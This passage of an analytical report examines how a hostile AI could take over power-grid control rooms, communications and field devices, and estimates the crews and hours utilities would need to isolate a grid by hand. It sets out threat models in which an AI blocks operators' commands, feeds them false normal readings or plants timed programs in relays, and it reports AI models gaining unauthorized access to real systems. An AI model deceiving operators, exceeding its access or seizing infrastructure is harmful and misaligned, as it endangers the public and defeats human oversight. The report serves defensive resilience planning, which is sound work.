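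The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because copies of the same model may keep getting stuck at the same point. It also assumes nobody notices the failures, though each one gives defenders a chance to detect the intrusion and disconnect the other substations. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but scored only 52% on evasion, almost the same as its predecessor. Using many agents would therefore probably make coordination less of a limit, and staying undetected at so many sites would become the harder problem.

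Defenders can use the same tools. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic explains that staff can repeat such an attack after changing the defences to see whether the changes worked.

### When operators give the AI access

An AI wouldn't have to break in if a utility had already connected it to the control system. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how grid operators use AI to forecast demand minutes to days ahead and to predict events on the grid. In these uses the AI advises, and operators decide how much power to schedule and how much to keep in reserve. Some aggregators go further and use AI to help direct the flow of power from customers' solar panels and batteries. Control rooms have also long allowed conventional programs, such as automatic generation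 control, to act without an operator's approval.

In an emergency, it is harder to distinguish an AI that advises from one that acts. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tool to counter attacks that make a grid's own oscillations grow until equipment fails. The tool reads ten seconds of measurements and classifies each block of customers as safe or unsafe to disconnect. The paper leaves the final decision to an "operator-type entity", which could be a person or another program.

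In simulations on a small standard test grid, 95% of the disconnections that the tool labelled safe stabilised the system. Disconnecting the same block of customers stopped one simulated attack but made another worse, so an operator could not check the advice against a fixed rule. With only seconds to decide, the operator would have to accept the tool's list of disconnections or ignore it. A hostile AI that produced the list would have much of the power of one that could open the breakers itself.

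How much of the control system an AI could hold depends more on its connection than on whether the utility calls it an adviser. A forecasting tool needs only incoming measurements, which the utility can supply through a one-way data diode. A tool with an account on SCADA may be able to do much more. If many utilities bought the same tool from one supplier, an AI that controlled the supplier's service could reach all of them, even if their substations differed.

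### The shared-channel argument

Tackett and colleagues assume that operators can still disconnect customers during an attack. They reason that an attacker who operates equipment remotely needs communications, often has to share them with the defenders, and so can't shut them down completely without losing control too. They call the assumption "somewhat fair" and add that operators could disconnect customers at many places across the grid. The paper does not cover an attack that compromises those places on a large scale.

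The argument is strongest if the attacker can only turn the whole network on or off. An AI that controlled the network equipment or the site gateways could instead pass its own commands and discard the control room's, or deliver harmless readings and hold back alarms. Operators would see a working link and might not realise for some time that their commands or alarms were being blocked.

An attacker may also no longer need the link. In Poland, the attackers disabled the devices that the distribution companies needed for remote control and reset the firewalls through which they had entered. They could give up the link because they wanted to do damage once and leave. An AI that wanted lasting control would have a stronger reason to keep the link open, at least until somebody tried to take that control away.

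Instructions left inside the devices weaken the argument further. An AI could leave programs in the relays or controllers that act at a set time or in response to a local measurement, without needing communications. But once a crew had pulled the communications cables at a substation, the AI could not correct those programs or find out that the crew had padlocked a disconnect switch, so the crew would face only what the AI had prepared in advance.

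The part of the argument that still holds mostly helps the defenders. If the AI and the operators depend on the same link, people can cut it to end the AI's hostile control, but the operators lose remote control too. Field crews then have to do the switching by hand, so the shared link is a poor reason to think that a utility can manage without them.

### One company, one region or one country

The table gives a judgment of how plausible each case is at three scales. The evidence is too thin for numerical probabilities.

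| Scale | Control-room case | Communications case | Device case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Plausible now | Plausible now for many of its sites | Plausible at some sites; at all of them only if the equipment is very uniform |
| One region | Plausible if one company runs the region's switching, otherwise harder | Possible, especially if the companies share carriers or suppliers | Unlikely |
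| One country | Unlikely in the United States; possible where one company runs transmission | Unlikely | Very unlikely without a route through major equipment makers |

People have already done most of what the first two cases require at a single company. In 2015, attackers in Ukraine took over control-room systems and altered site gateways. AI models have also begun to gain unauthorized access to real organisations' systems, if only by accident. Anthropic has described four such incidents involving Claude models, which followed tests that should have been confined to simulations. None of this shows that an AI could take over a well-defended utility, but a utility would be unwise to rule it out.

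How much of a regional grid one AI could control depends largely on who owns the switches. In much of the United States, a regional operator such as PJM directs the grid, but the utilities that own the lines operate the breakers. An AI in the regional operator's software could give false instructions, but utility staff could refuse them. To command the breakers directly, it would have to enter several companies' systems and stay hidden in each. In a country with a single transmission company, such as Ukraine, one intrusion could reach the whole high-voltage network.

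Control of individual devices is the hardest kind to spread, because the AI has to get into many types of relay and controller, some of which have no network connection. The two relays disabled in Poland are far fewer than a region contains. A corrupted update from a large manufacturer could reach devices at several companies, but many utilities test updates first and install them gradually, which would give someone time to notice the problem.

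A real intrusion would probably be uneven, with the AI holding the control room at one utility, the gateways at another and a few relays at a third. Staff might not know what it held at their own utility. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how attackers had reached the small heat plant, even with no AI working against its investigators. A crew sent out on the first night would have to prepare for the worst case not yet ruled out.

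## What crews did when remote control was lost

At least twice, both times in Ukraine, people have recovered a power network by hand after intruders took over its controls. In 2015, field crews at three regional companies restored power to about 225,000 customers within hours, without using remote control. In a smaller outage near Kyiv in 2016, staff restored one transmission substation in an hour and a quarter. The 2015 crews closed breakers to restore supply, whereas a crew isolating a city would open them. The best-documented examples of people cutting off a supply by hand come from a gas explosion in California and from power rationing in South Africa.

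### The attack of December 2015

The three companies were Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, which distribute electricity in different parts of Ukraine. Intruders had been inside their office networks for at least six months and had stolen the passwords they needed to reach the control systems. On 23 December 2015 they attacked all three companies within 30 minutes, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. This account is based on interviews by US officials who travelled to Ukraine. They could not examine the technical evidence themselves, but the interviews and documents agreed with each other. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

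At two of the companies, operators saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how staff filmed this but could not stop it, because their mice and keyboards no longer had any effect. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the attackers had also changed passwords so that the operators couldn't log back in. At Kyivoblenergo, the attackers sent commands from a remote copy of the control software instead of taking over an operator's screen. Each company used a different control system, and the attackers had learned to operate all three.

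The attackers had control for about an hour, then tried to stop anyone from using the remote controls to undo their work. They ruined the gateway devices at at least 16 substations, which staff could not repair remotely and had to replace. They also erased computers and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. At 6 p.m. one company lost backup power to a critical control center and could not restart its system.

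Thousands of automated calls meanwhile flooded the telephone lines. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Kyivoblenergo's call center was out of action for three hours, so the company could not learn from customers where the power was off. Without working screens, the control room had few other sources of information. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by the US electricity industry's information-sharing center and specialists from the training company SANS, concludes that the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers than to keep outage reports from the company.

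Published accounts differ on how many substations were lost and which company lost them. E-ISAC attributes 30 to Kyivoblenergo, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. Some popular accounts attribute the same 30 to Prykarpattyaoblenergo. The attribution to Kyivoblenergo is better supported, because the numbers come from that company's own notice to customers, which SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reproduced soon after the attack.

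E-ISAC also gives a total of "at least 27" for all three companies, which is too low if one of them lost 30, though it adds that the true number is probably higher. Idaho National Laboratory put the total at roughly 53 in its 2020 training exercise and at 57 or more in its 2022 study. The often-quoted 30 is therefore probably one company's share of a total above 50.

### How the crews restored the power

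According to an Idaho National Laboratory study, engineers took the SCADA control system offline and then switched to manual operation. In another passage of the study, the attackers took it offline, so it is not entirely clear who did it. If the staff did, they deliberately gave up remote control to end the attackers' control of the system.

Crews then drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers on site. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m., about three hours and 20 minutes after the attack there began. SANS gives a range of three to six hours for all the companies. The 2020 training exercise gives less than four hours, and OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives one to six. Kyivoblenergo's time is the most reliable of these because the company announced it to its customers.

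The attackers probably helped the crews by ruining the gateways, because they could no longer send commands through them either. A breaker that a crew had closed at one of those substations was therefore likely to stay closed. Crews facing an AI that had left the gateways working would have to unplug them first.

Power was restored long before remote control was. Two months after the attack, all three companies were still running under what CISA calls constrained operations, with crews operating breakers by hand. According to Sobczak and Behr, the companies did not trust their networks enough to return to normal. During those months, closing a breaker that an operator could once have closed from a desk might need a crew and a vehicle. Isolating a grid by hand could require similar staffing, since crews may have to keep switching manually until specialists have checked or rebuilt the control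 system.

Conditions that day were also fairly favorable. Temperatures in much of Ukraine were above 10°C, although December is normally freezing. Two of the affected areas were mostly rural, people there were used to power cuts, and hospitals had their own generators. E-ISAC rates the effect on the national power system as low because only a small share of the country's customers lost power, and only for a few hours.

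### Whether a more automated utility could do the same

Ukraine's substations still had manual controls from the Soviet period, and the companies had people who knew how to use them. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the crews who "knew where to go" and found the tripped breakers, the US energy news service E&E News reported in 2016. SANS also praised the recovery, but warned that utilities more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

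Several people who knew the American grid well shared that concern. Michael Assante of SANS, Tim Roxey of NERC and Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory had already argued for putting people and non-programmable backup controls into the most vital parts of the grid. They recalled "Fred", a worker from an earlier generation who slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for industrial control systems, said a utility with its staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one whose equipment is scattered across several states.

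The three Ukrainian companies had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations, and E-ISAC thinks this was part of what interested the attackers. The companies had kept their hand controls when they added automation, which other utilities could also do. E-ISAC found nothing in the method of attack that was specific to Ukraine, although it expected the effects to differ from country to country.

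Some American executives were also confident. Tom Fanning, then head of the large utility Southern Company, said that the industry could run the grid manually because it "used to do it". This is weak evidence, since the people who used to do it may have retired and the equipment may have changed. In a joint review, NERC and federal regulators found that all nine utilities they examined had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but they also wrote 102 pages on ways to strengthen such plans. Blackout plans may also not account for a control system that works against the operators.

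Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence. Thomas wanted companies to focus on better patches and secure code instead. That is a reasonable point about budgets, but it doesn't help a utility whose defences have already failed.

SANS's warning seems right for a utility that has removed its hand controls or lost the people who can use them. The amount of automation matters less than whether the utility kept its older controls. Ukraine's experience since 2015 supports this. The 2016 recovery also depended on manual control, and some observers of the war that began in 2022 attribute part of the grid's resistance to cyberattacks to skilled use of manual overrides. But all of this evidence comes from one country, and no American utility has had to restore dozens of substations by hand after a cyberattack.

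The intruders got beyond the control room to the site gateways, but crews could still rely on the equipment between the panel and the breaker. The attack therefore also left untested one of the hardest problems, which Assante raised by asking what a utility would do if it no longer trusted its substations and the devices in them, and how it would bring the grid back. CISA advised companies to prepare for something close to this, writing that their emergency plans should assume that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

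### Why isolating differs from restoring

The Ukrainian crews could work through the substations one at a time. Each breaker they closed brought some customers back immediately, and a crew that arrived late delayed only the customers on its own substation. The example city, however, is not cut off until the last of the six crews finishes.

The attackers had also finished by about 4:30 p.m. Crews then faced broken equipment and missing information, but apparently nobody was still sending commands to undo their work. An AI might respond to the first padlocked switch by changing something at sites the crews hadn't reached yet. The times from Ukraine are therefore optimistic estimates for isolating a grid under hostile control, even if the distances and equipment are similar.

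In other ways, isolation is easier than restoring power. The Ukrainian companies had to recover more than 50 substations and work out where the power was off while their telephones were jammed. A utility that wants to separate a city knows in advance which six substations matter and can send a crew straight to each. Opening a healthy breaker also avoids the risk of feeding current into a damaged line, which is why someone should check the line before closing a breaker.

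Recovery can take much longer at a power station than at a substation, because staff may have to inspect and restart a whole plant, whereas a breaker needs a single movement. The four-day outage at the small British power station that hackers shut down in July 2026 is therefore a poor guide to switching times.

### San Bruno: 95 minutes to close two valves

On 9 September 2010, a high-pressure gas pipeline burst under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Gas was reaching the break from both north and south, so workers had to close the nearest valve on each side by hand. The two valves were about 1.5 miles apart. A crew isolating part of a power grid similarly has to disconnect every line into it.

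The pipeline's owner, the utility PG&E, took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company from the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, shows how the company spent that time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:11 p.m. | The pipeline bursts |
| 6:18 | PG&E's dispatch center learns of the explosion |
| 6:23 | Dispatch sends one service representative to look at the scene, but no crew qualified to close the valves |
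| 6:35 | Two mechanics report to a company yard on their own initiative |
| 7:06 | The mechanics decide to leave for the valves, without an official order |
| 7:30 | They close the southern valve |
| 7:46 | They close the northern valve |

The first 55 minutes passed before the mechanics set out. They then needed 40 minutes to drive to both valves, identify them and close them. The NTSB found that the company had held them at the yard unnecessarily, and that they might have left even later if they had waited for orders.

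The delay came mainly from confusion in the control room. One operator later told investigators that he knew within seven minutes that this pipeline had broken, but at 6:55 a colleague still believed the fire came from one of the smaller pipes that serve houses. Nobody was clearly in charge. Several operators phoned the same supervisor without knowing others already had, and staff spent much of the first 90 minutes briefing company officials. The control room was also dealing with a fault at a distant terminal, where electrical work had disrupted the control of gas pressure.

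PG&E could have reduced the flow sooner by closing remotely controlled valves at a station farther away. At 7:25 an operator said the control room would rather have the mechanics close the nearer valves by hand, so that fewer customers would lose gas. Two minutes later a supervisor at the scene asked for the remote valves to be closed, and the operator closed them. Officials deciding whether to cut off a city would face the same choice between a quick cut that affects many people and a slower one that affects fewer.

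NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report* calls the 95 minutes "excessively long". The agency told PG&E to name one person to take command in a large emergency, give everyone else specific duties, write checklists and hold regular drills. These measures are inexpensive and apply directly to a grid. PG&E's staff hesitated although a large fire was visible and nobody was deceiving them. Operators who only suspect that an AI is inside their control system would have less evidence, and might easily spend longer deciding what to do than the crews spend on the road.

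### Switching off parts of Johannesburg

When South Africa's power stations cannot meet demand, utilities shed load by timetable rather than by relay, cutting off one group of areas after another for a few hours each. NERSA's *Electricity Supply* (2024), the national code for these cuts, has stages from 1 to 16, which range from cutting off one block of customers at a time to cutting off everyone at once. South Africa first used such cuts nationally in 2008.

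In Johannesburg, staff of the municipal utility, City Power, have done some of the switching for load-shedding by hand. During Stage 4 cuts in October 2021, the company said the constant switching on and off was stretching its resources, "with some done manually", according to HeraldLIVE's *Joburg City Power battling frequency of load-shedding and vandalism* (2021). Daily Maverick reported that in 2022 a city councillor told residents that half of the operators were busy switching areas every two hours. A City Power spokesman agreed that the utility could not cope with Stage 4.

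Utility workers have repeatedly cut off parts of a large city on purpose as part of their normal duties, which is probably the closest everyday parallel to isolating a grid by hand. However, they worked on the local network, and the areas they switched off went dark, so nobody had to keep an isolated area powered. They also had a timetable, working radios or telephones, and no intruder. The press reports don't separate the areas that staff switched by hand from those that the control room switched remotely, so they don't provide a reliable time per substation.

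Running a network by hand can quickly use up the available people. TechCentral reported in June 2021 that City Power was understood to have too few operators to do this during load shedding. The same operators had to handle problems in different parts of the city, and customers in some suburbs waited one to three hours after a scheduled cut for power to return. That week the company had fewer than 50 repair teams, including contractors, for more than 1,200 open jobs. Staff coordinated much of the work through dozens of WhatsApp groups, which an AI that controlled the telephone and data networks could read or block.

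Bringing an area back caused more trouble than cutting it off. When power returns after two hours, many appliances start drawing current at once, and the surge can trip the breaker again. When that happened, City Power had to send an operator to reconnect the area in parts and see which ones stayed on. One small substation also caught fire on a Monday, and again on the Wednesday when workers restored power after repairing it. Officials who order an isolation should therefore plan from the start for the crews who will have to restore power.

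NERSA says the code could not adopt more refined ways of choosing whom to cut off, partly because of the industry's lack of investment in technology, including systems for fast remote switching. The same lack of investment has kept some of Johannesburg's operators in practice at manual switching. A utility that automates all of its switching will be faster on an ordinary day, but its staff may have little recent experience of switching by hand at the site.

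### Rearranging the supply at Heathrow

A large site can be slow to reconnect even when power is available at its boundary. Late on 20 March 2025, a fire at North Hyde substation in west London cut off one of Heathrow Airport's three grid supplies. The other two still worked, but the airport closed for most of the next day. Britain's National Energy System Operator, which investigated for the government, found that rearranging the airport's internal network to use the remaining supplies takes roughly 10 to 12 hours. Staff also had to restart and check systems that had lost power before normal flights could resume.

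The Heathrow engineers' experience is relevant to any site that sits across a planned boundary, although they were reconnecting equipment rather than isolating it and were not fighting an intruder. A hospital or airport may have one supply from inside the isolated area and another from outside. Opening the tie lines might take minutes once crews are in place, but moving such a site safely to a single supply could take half a day. Planners would need to start that work well before they order the final breaker to open.

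### Control rooms that lose their tools

Control rooms lose some of their tools fairly often, even without an attack. Operators in North America report to NERC when a control center loses the ability to monitor or control its equipment for 30 minutes or more. They report dozens of these events a year. Most end within a few hours, and customers rarely notice. Typical causes are software faults, failed communications and mistakes during maintenance.

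A breaker stays open or closed unless something moves it, so if a control room loses remote control on a calm day, power keeps flowing through the same lines. In 2016, a SANS analyst who had seen many SCADA systems fail without an outage made this point to explain why erasing computers could not by itself have blacked out Ukraine. Operators can telephone staff at important substations, ask a neighbouring control centre to watch the shared lines, and wait for technicians to restart the server.

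These events show that a grid can run for a while without its control room, but they were ordinary outages, so they are weak evidence about hostile control. Their short recovery times are also a poor guide to recovering from hostile control, because technicians who restart a failed server normally trust it as soon as it works. The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours but were still switching by hand two months later, largely because they needed time to trust their systems again.

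Losing a tool matters much more when something else goes wrong and nobody realises the tool has failed. This happened before the blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working, and its operators did not know they were missing warnings as lines failed. According to NERSA's code, the final cascade took only three minutes, but cutting off some customers in the two hours before it could have prevented the blackout. An AI could deliberately use up that time by keeping a false but normal-looking picture on the operators' screens.

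The table compares the events. Times run from the start of each event unless it states otherwise.

| Event | Action by hand | Number of sites | Hours | Lost or hostile control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Crews set substations to manual and closed breakers | Probably more than 50 | About 3 to 6 for most customers; manual switching for over two months | Hostile, then lost |
| Near Kyiv, December 2016 | Staff switched to manual control and restored supply | 1 | 1.25 | Hostile |
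| San Bruno, September 2010 | Mechanics closed two gas valves | 2 | 1.6, of which 0.7 came after they set out | Neither; the two valves had no remote control |
| Johannesburg load shedding, 2021–22 | Operators switched areas off and on again | Varied with the stage | About 2 per cut; in some suburbs, 1 to 3 more before power returned | Neither |
| Heathrow, March 2025 | Engineers rearranged the internal supply | 1 airport | Roughly 10 to 12 for the rearrangement | Neither; one supply had failed |
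| Ordinary control-room failures in North America | Often none, beyond telephoning or staffing substations | Usually 1 control center | From 0.5 to a few | Lost |

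## How many crews and how many hours

No published study appears to estimate how many crews or hours it would take to isolate part of a grid by hand while an AI controlled its switching systems. The closest official work is a 2017 study by NERC and FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, of how utilities would restart a grid without SCADA. It gives neither a number of crews nor a time per substation. A rough estimate is still possible because the job is mostly calling people in, driving and switching. Isolating the example city would take about an hour and a half in good conditions, with one crew for each of its six tie lines. Switching off every substation in a small country would take around eight hours with 40 crews. Keeping people at those substations afterwards would take many more workers than either job.

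### A formula for the switching time

Suppose a utility has N sites to switch and C crews, and each crew drives from one site to the next until all the sites are done. The total time is:

T = m + ⌈N/C⌉ × (t + s)

Here m is the time to mobilise, from the order until the crews set off. The travel time to each site is t, and the time a crew spends there finding the right breaker, opening it, checking its position and reporting back is s. The brackets mean that N/C is rounded up to a whole number, which is the number of rounds the crews must make.

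Suppose m is 45 minutes, t is 30 minutes and s is 20 minutes, which are plausible guesses, not measurements. With 30 sites and 10 crews, each crew makes three rounds of 50 minutes, so the job takes 45 + 150 = 195 minutes, or 3 hours 15 minutes. Five crews would need six rounds and 5 hours 45 minutes. In the example city, six crews could each take one tie-line substation and finish in 1 hour 35 minutes, while two crews would need 3 hours 15 minutes.

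Because the number of rounds is rounded up, a few extra crews sometimes make no difference. Thirty sites take three rounds with either 10 or 14 crews, but a fifteenth crew cuts that to two rounds, or 2 hours 25 minutes. In practice, the distances between sites vary and a dispatcher can send whichever crew finishes early to the next site, so the extra crews would help a little.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats every crew as equally fast. One crew may be delayed by a locked gate, a seized handle or the wrong drawings, and the city is separate only when the slowest crew has finished. If each of the six crews has a 90% chance of finishing within 1 hour 35 minutes, and their delays are independent, the chance that all six do is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A spare seventh crew waiting somewhere central would therefore be useful, even though the formula gives it no value.

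### Comparing the formula with real events

Recorded times can replace some of the guesses. After the San Bruno pipeline explosion, two mechanics left for the valves 48 minutes after the dispatch center learned of the explosion, close to the 45 minutes assumed here. They then needed 40 minutes for two valves, or 20 minutes each including the driving. That is much less than the 50 minutes in the formula, but the valves were only about 1.5 miles apart. Substations at the edge of a region could easily be an hour apart.

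After the 2016 outage near Kyiv, staff spent up to 45 minutes on the switching needed to bring one whole transmission substation back. That time is a better guide to switching off an entire substation than to opening one tie line.

The 2015 attack is the only case with dozens of sites. Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations and restored power to all affected customers in about 3 hours 20 minutes. The formula gives 3 hours 15 minutes for 30 sites and 10 crews. This close match is largely luck, because published accounts don't give the number of crews the company sent. With the assumed times, the company would have needed at least 10 crews, which is believable for a regional distributor. With shorter drives, fewer could have been enough. Some of the smaller substations may have come back without a visit, when crews restored the larger ones that fed them.

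Even so, the formula's estimate of several hours seems to be roughly the right scale for a few dozen substations. For isolation under hostile control, the formula gives only a minimum, because crews would also have to unplug gateways and padlock disconnects.

### Three jobs of different size in Lithuania

"Isolating an area by hand" can mean opening its tie lines, opening every substation inside it, or keeping people at those substations for weeks afterwards. These tasks differ greatly in scale. Lithuania's transmission grid operator, Litgrid, for example, counts 9 lines to other countries and more than 240 transformer substations.

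| Job | Sites | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the interconnection lines | 9 at most | 18, in 9 crews | 1 h 35 min if all can open at once; about 3 to 3.5 h if they open one after another |
| Opening every substation | At least 240 | 80, in 40 crews | 8 h 15 min |
| Staffing every substation afterwards | At least 240 | 960 a day | Until specialists trust the control system again |

The table uses the same mobilisation and travel times as before and two people per crew. For a whole substation, it uses the Kyiv switching time of 45 minutes instead of 20. Some of the nine lines may end at the same substation, so there could be fewer than nine sites.

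The longer time for the interconnection lines comes from Lithuania's experience on 8 February 2025, when the Baltic states left the Russian-run grid. Litgrid's chief said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Lithuania and Latvia disconnected from Russian power grid, LRT says* (2025) that Lithuania's operators opened one line, a second 10 to 15 minutes later, a third after a similar pause, and the line to Belarus about 30 minutes after that. The pauses presumably gave them time to check that the grid had settled. Nine crews working by hand would have the same reason to wait between lines. Eight pauses of 10 to 15 minutes add 80 to 120 minutes to the 1 hour 35 minutes, and more crews cannot shorten them.

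The Baltic separation took about two and a half hours. Ukrainian News' *Three former Soviet republics now Baltic states officially disconnect* reports that Lithuania disconnected its lines to the Russian territory of Kaliningrad at around 6:40 a.m. The lines to Belarus followed at 7:30 and Latvia's at 8:00. All three countries were separate by 9:09, according to LRT's *Baltics disconnect from Russian power grid, start isolated operation* (2025). The operators on both sides were cooperating, and the Russian side asked to start early.

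Much of the work had been done in advance. Lithuania once had 11 lines to Belarus and six to Kaliningrad, but LRT reports that only one line to Belarus and three to Kaliningrad were still in use on the day, so operators had to open four lines instead of 17. *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid* (2025), from Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, describes several years of preparation and more than 40 projects in four countries, including new lines and substations and machines that help keep the grid stable. All this came before a test of running alone that was planned to last about a day. When a utility first suspects it may lose control of its switching, it could open some of the tie lines it can safely do without, so that crews have fewer to open in an emergency.

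Opening all 240 substations is a much bigger job and would black out the country. Officials would have reason to order it only if they believed an AI could do worse damage with the power on. Forty crews would need six rounds, while 20 would need 12 rounds, which would take 15 hours 45 minutes. Nobody should work much longer than that without relief, so a utility with fewer than 20 crews would need a second set of people to finish.

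### Who would stay at the substations

A crew can usually leave once it has opened and locked a tie line. But if the control room has lost its remote readings, or can't trust them, somebody has to stay to read meters, operate switches when instructed and check that nothing has moved. Keeping two people at a site in 12-hour shifts takes four people a day. Staffing Lithuania's nine interconnection lines would take 36 people a day, compared with 960 for all its substations. A large region with 500 substations would need 2,000 a day.

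Based on Knake's count of 55,000 substations, the whole United States would need 220,000 people a day, assuming nobody takes a day off. If each person worked every other day, the total would double to 440,000.

The United States has too few people in the relevant trades to staff every substation around the clock. In May 2025 it had 131,070 electrical power-line installers and repairers and 20,720 people who repair electrical equipment in power stations, substations and relays, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026). Together they come to about 152,000, which is 68,000 fewer than needed. The 20,720 technicians alone could staff about 5,200 substations around the clock, fewer than one in ten.

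Even these figures overstate the number of people who could do the switching. Utilities authorise each person individually, often for particular equipment or voltages, because a switching mistake can kill someone or black out a town. The official categories are based on trades and don't record this authority. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines the technicians' job as inspecting, testing, repairing or maintaining equipment, and the category includes people who work in generating stations. Someone may test relays for years without being authorised to open a transmission breaker on instruction. Line workers, according to BLS, install and repair cables and put up poles and towers. Many of them work on local distribution lines or for construction contractors.

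The two categories also leave out supervisors, who are counted separately, and some engineers who know the substations well. These people could help, but adding either group is unlikely to close the gap. A utility would have to work out its own number from its authorisation records, and that number would be more useful to it than any national total.

The workforce can't grow quickly either. Line workers need long-term on-the-job training, according to BLS's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, and this normally means more than a year. On the same page, BLS projects 8,400 more jobs between 2024 and 2034, about an eighth of the shortfall.

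After a hurricane, utilities that are short of crews borrow them from companies the storm missed. If an AI had reached several companies' control systems, or the companies feared it had, each would want to keep its own crews. In a 2012 study of catastrophes, NERC advised utilities to consider how their recovery plans would change if they could not rely on mutual support. It also recommended planning for the loss of the main and backup control centers together. Utilities would then need people in the field but would have lost the usual means of directing them.

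Sites could need staffing for months. A 2016 blog post in the trade publication Control Global describes an American utility that lost its SCADA system to a cyberattack. No equipment was damaged, but the utility took about four months to recover and had to keep people at its substations during that time. This is weak evidence because the passage doesn't name the utility, but it is consistent with Ukraine, where, according to the same post, crews were still operating the grid manually more than four months after the 2015 attack. Over 120 days, nine Lithuanian sites would take 4,320 individual shifts, and 240 sites would take more than 115,000.

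In *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), the North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, considered a complete loss of SCADA and EMS across several regions for several days. It found that replacing them with "humans, trucks, telephones" would work less well and could not continue indefinitely. The people doing the manual work would also be needed to repair the system and deal with ordinary faults. The group therefore expected utilities to start by doing many operations by hand and to cut back over time to a selected few. Isolation fits this pattern fairly well, since the tie lines need attention throughout the separation and many other substations can wait.

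### What eight American utilities planned to do

For the FERC and NERC study, investigators asked eight volunteer utilities to suppose that a blackout had happened and that SCADA, EMS or both had failed too. They then read the utilities' plans and visited each one. All eight utilities said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with more people, though they did not intend to put people at every substation. They expected the most difficulty with steps that several people have to coordinate, such as reconnecting customers in blocks small enough for the generators to supply. All eight estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day, and probably longer without SCADA.

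One utility had sorted its substations into three groups. It would keep skilled staff at its "base" substations 24 hours a day. From each base, crews would drive a fixed route to inspect the "route" substations. They would visit the remaining "non-route" substations only for a specific reason, such as storm damage.

This arrangement can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Suppose Lithuania chose 30 of its 240 substations as bases, put 150 on routes and left 60 unvisited. The bases would need 120 people a day. The patrols would need another 120 if, on each of two shifts, one two-person crew from each base drove a route of five substations. That makes 240 people a day instead of 960. With the illustrative travel and site times, a crew would return to each route substation about every four hours.

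Four hours between visits is probably acceptable when the remote system has only stopped responding, because breakers generally stay as the crew left them. If a hostile AI controlled the system, it would have four hours to operate a breaker that nobody was watching. The plan would therefore suit isolation only if crews had first physically secured the substations on the route. Every tie-line substation should probably be a base.

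The study also describes how some utilities, once switching at a substation is finished, send someone else to watch it so that the authorised switching staff can move on. The replacements may be workers who normally maintain or build transmission lines. They need to know how to read the meters and report what they see, and one utility was adding refresher training for this after a drill. The shortage of authorised staff then mainly limits how fast the utility can switch, and a larger group can share the weeks of watching that follow.

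Most of the utilities had field staff work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency. All of the utilities had staff who lived near the substations they would be sent to. Some had lists that named the person for each site. Others had found such lists hard to keep current because of vacations and illness, and preferred to have several trained people in each district, any of whom could go. This is probably the better choice for tie lines, where one missing person could delay the whole separation.

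The control room would also need extra people. One utility had a "communicator" who organised the readings that field staff phoned in. Some had "pinners", who tracked the state of each line and breaker with colored pins or marks on a paper diagram. Others would assign people to write a log, or to keep the regional coordinator informed so that operators could concentrate on switching. Utilities that had practised restoration without SCADA also expected to need security escorts at the sites. Adding one escort to each two-person crew would increase the field staff by half.

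Most of the utilities expected heavy traffic to slow their crews during a blackout, and one had arranged to use helicopters if the roads became impassable. A deliberate isolation starts while the power is still on, so crews can drive to the substations in normal traffic and wait there for the order.

If a cyberattack had disabled the control system and nobody knew whether the problem was solved, the utilities thought it might be more reliable to keep running separate islands than to join them and risk another wide blackout. They considered this workable for a while, at least on paper. They also said that starting the first generators and later connecting the islands did not depend on SCADA.

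The study is weaker evidence than its unanimous answers suggest. The utilities described their own abilities, and the investigators did not watch them restore anything. The investigators had also looked for companies they considered competent and that had been through blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, so less experienced utilities may do worse. Most of the eight had not included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. At about the same time, Knake suggested that the most valuable step available might be to require utilities to be able to switch to manual controls and to practise doing so every year.

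The investigators considered systems that had failed or stopped communicating. They did not examine how crews would cope with a system that was still sending commands, as in the AI scenario. A crew's late arrival is also less of a problem in restoration than in isolation.

### Which number matters most

The table changes one part of the estimate at a time, then shows three harder situations. All the times are illustrative.

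| Change | 30 sites, 10 crews | 6 tie-line sites, 6 crews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 h 15 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Mobilising takes twice as long | 4 h | 2 h 20 min |
| Travel takes twice as long | 4 h 45 min | 2 h 5 min |
| Work at each site takes twice as long | 4 h 15 min | 1 h 55 min |
| Half as many crews | 5 h 45 min | 2 h 25 min |
| At night | 4 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| In a storm at night | 9 h | 4 h 30 min |
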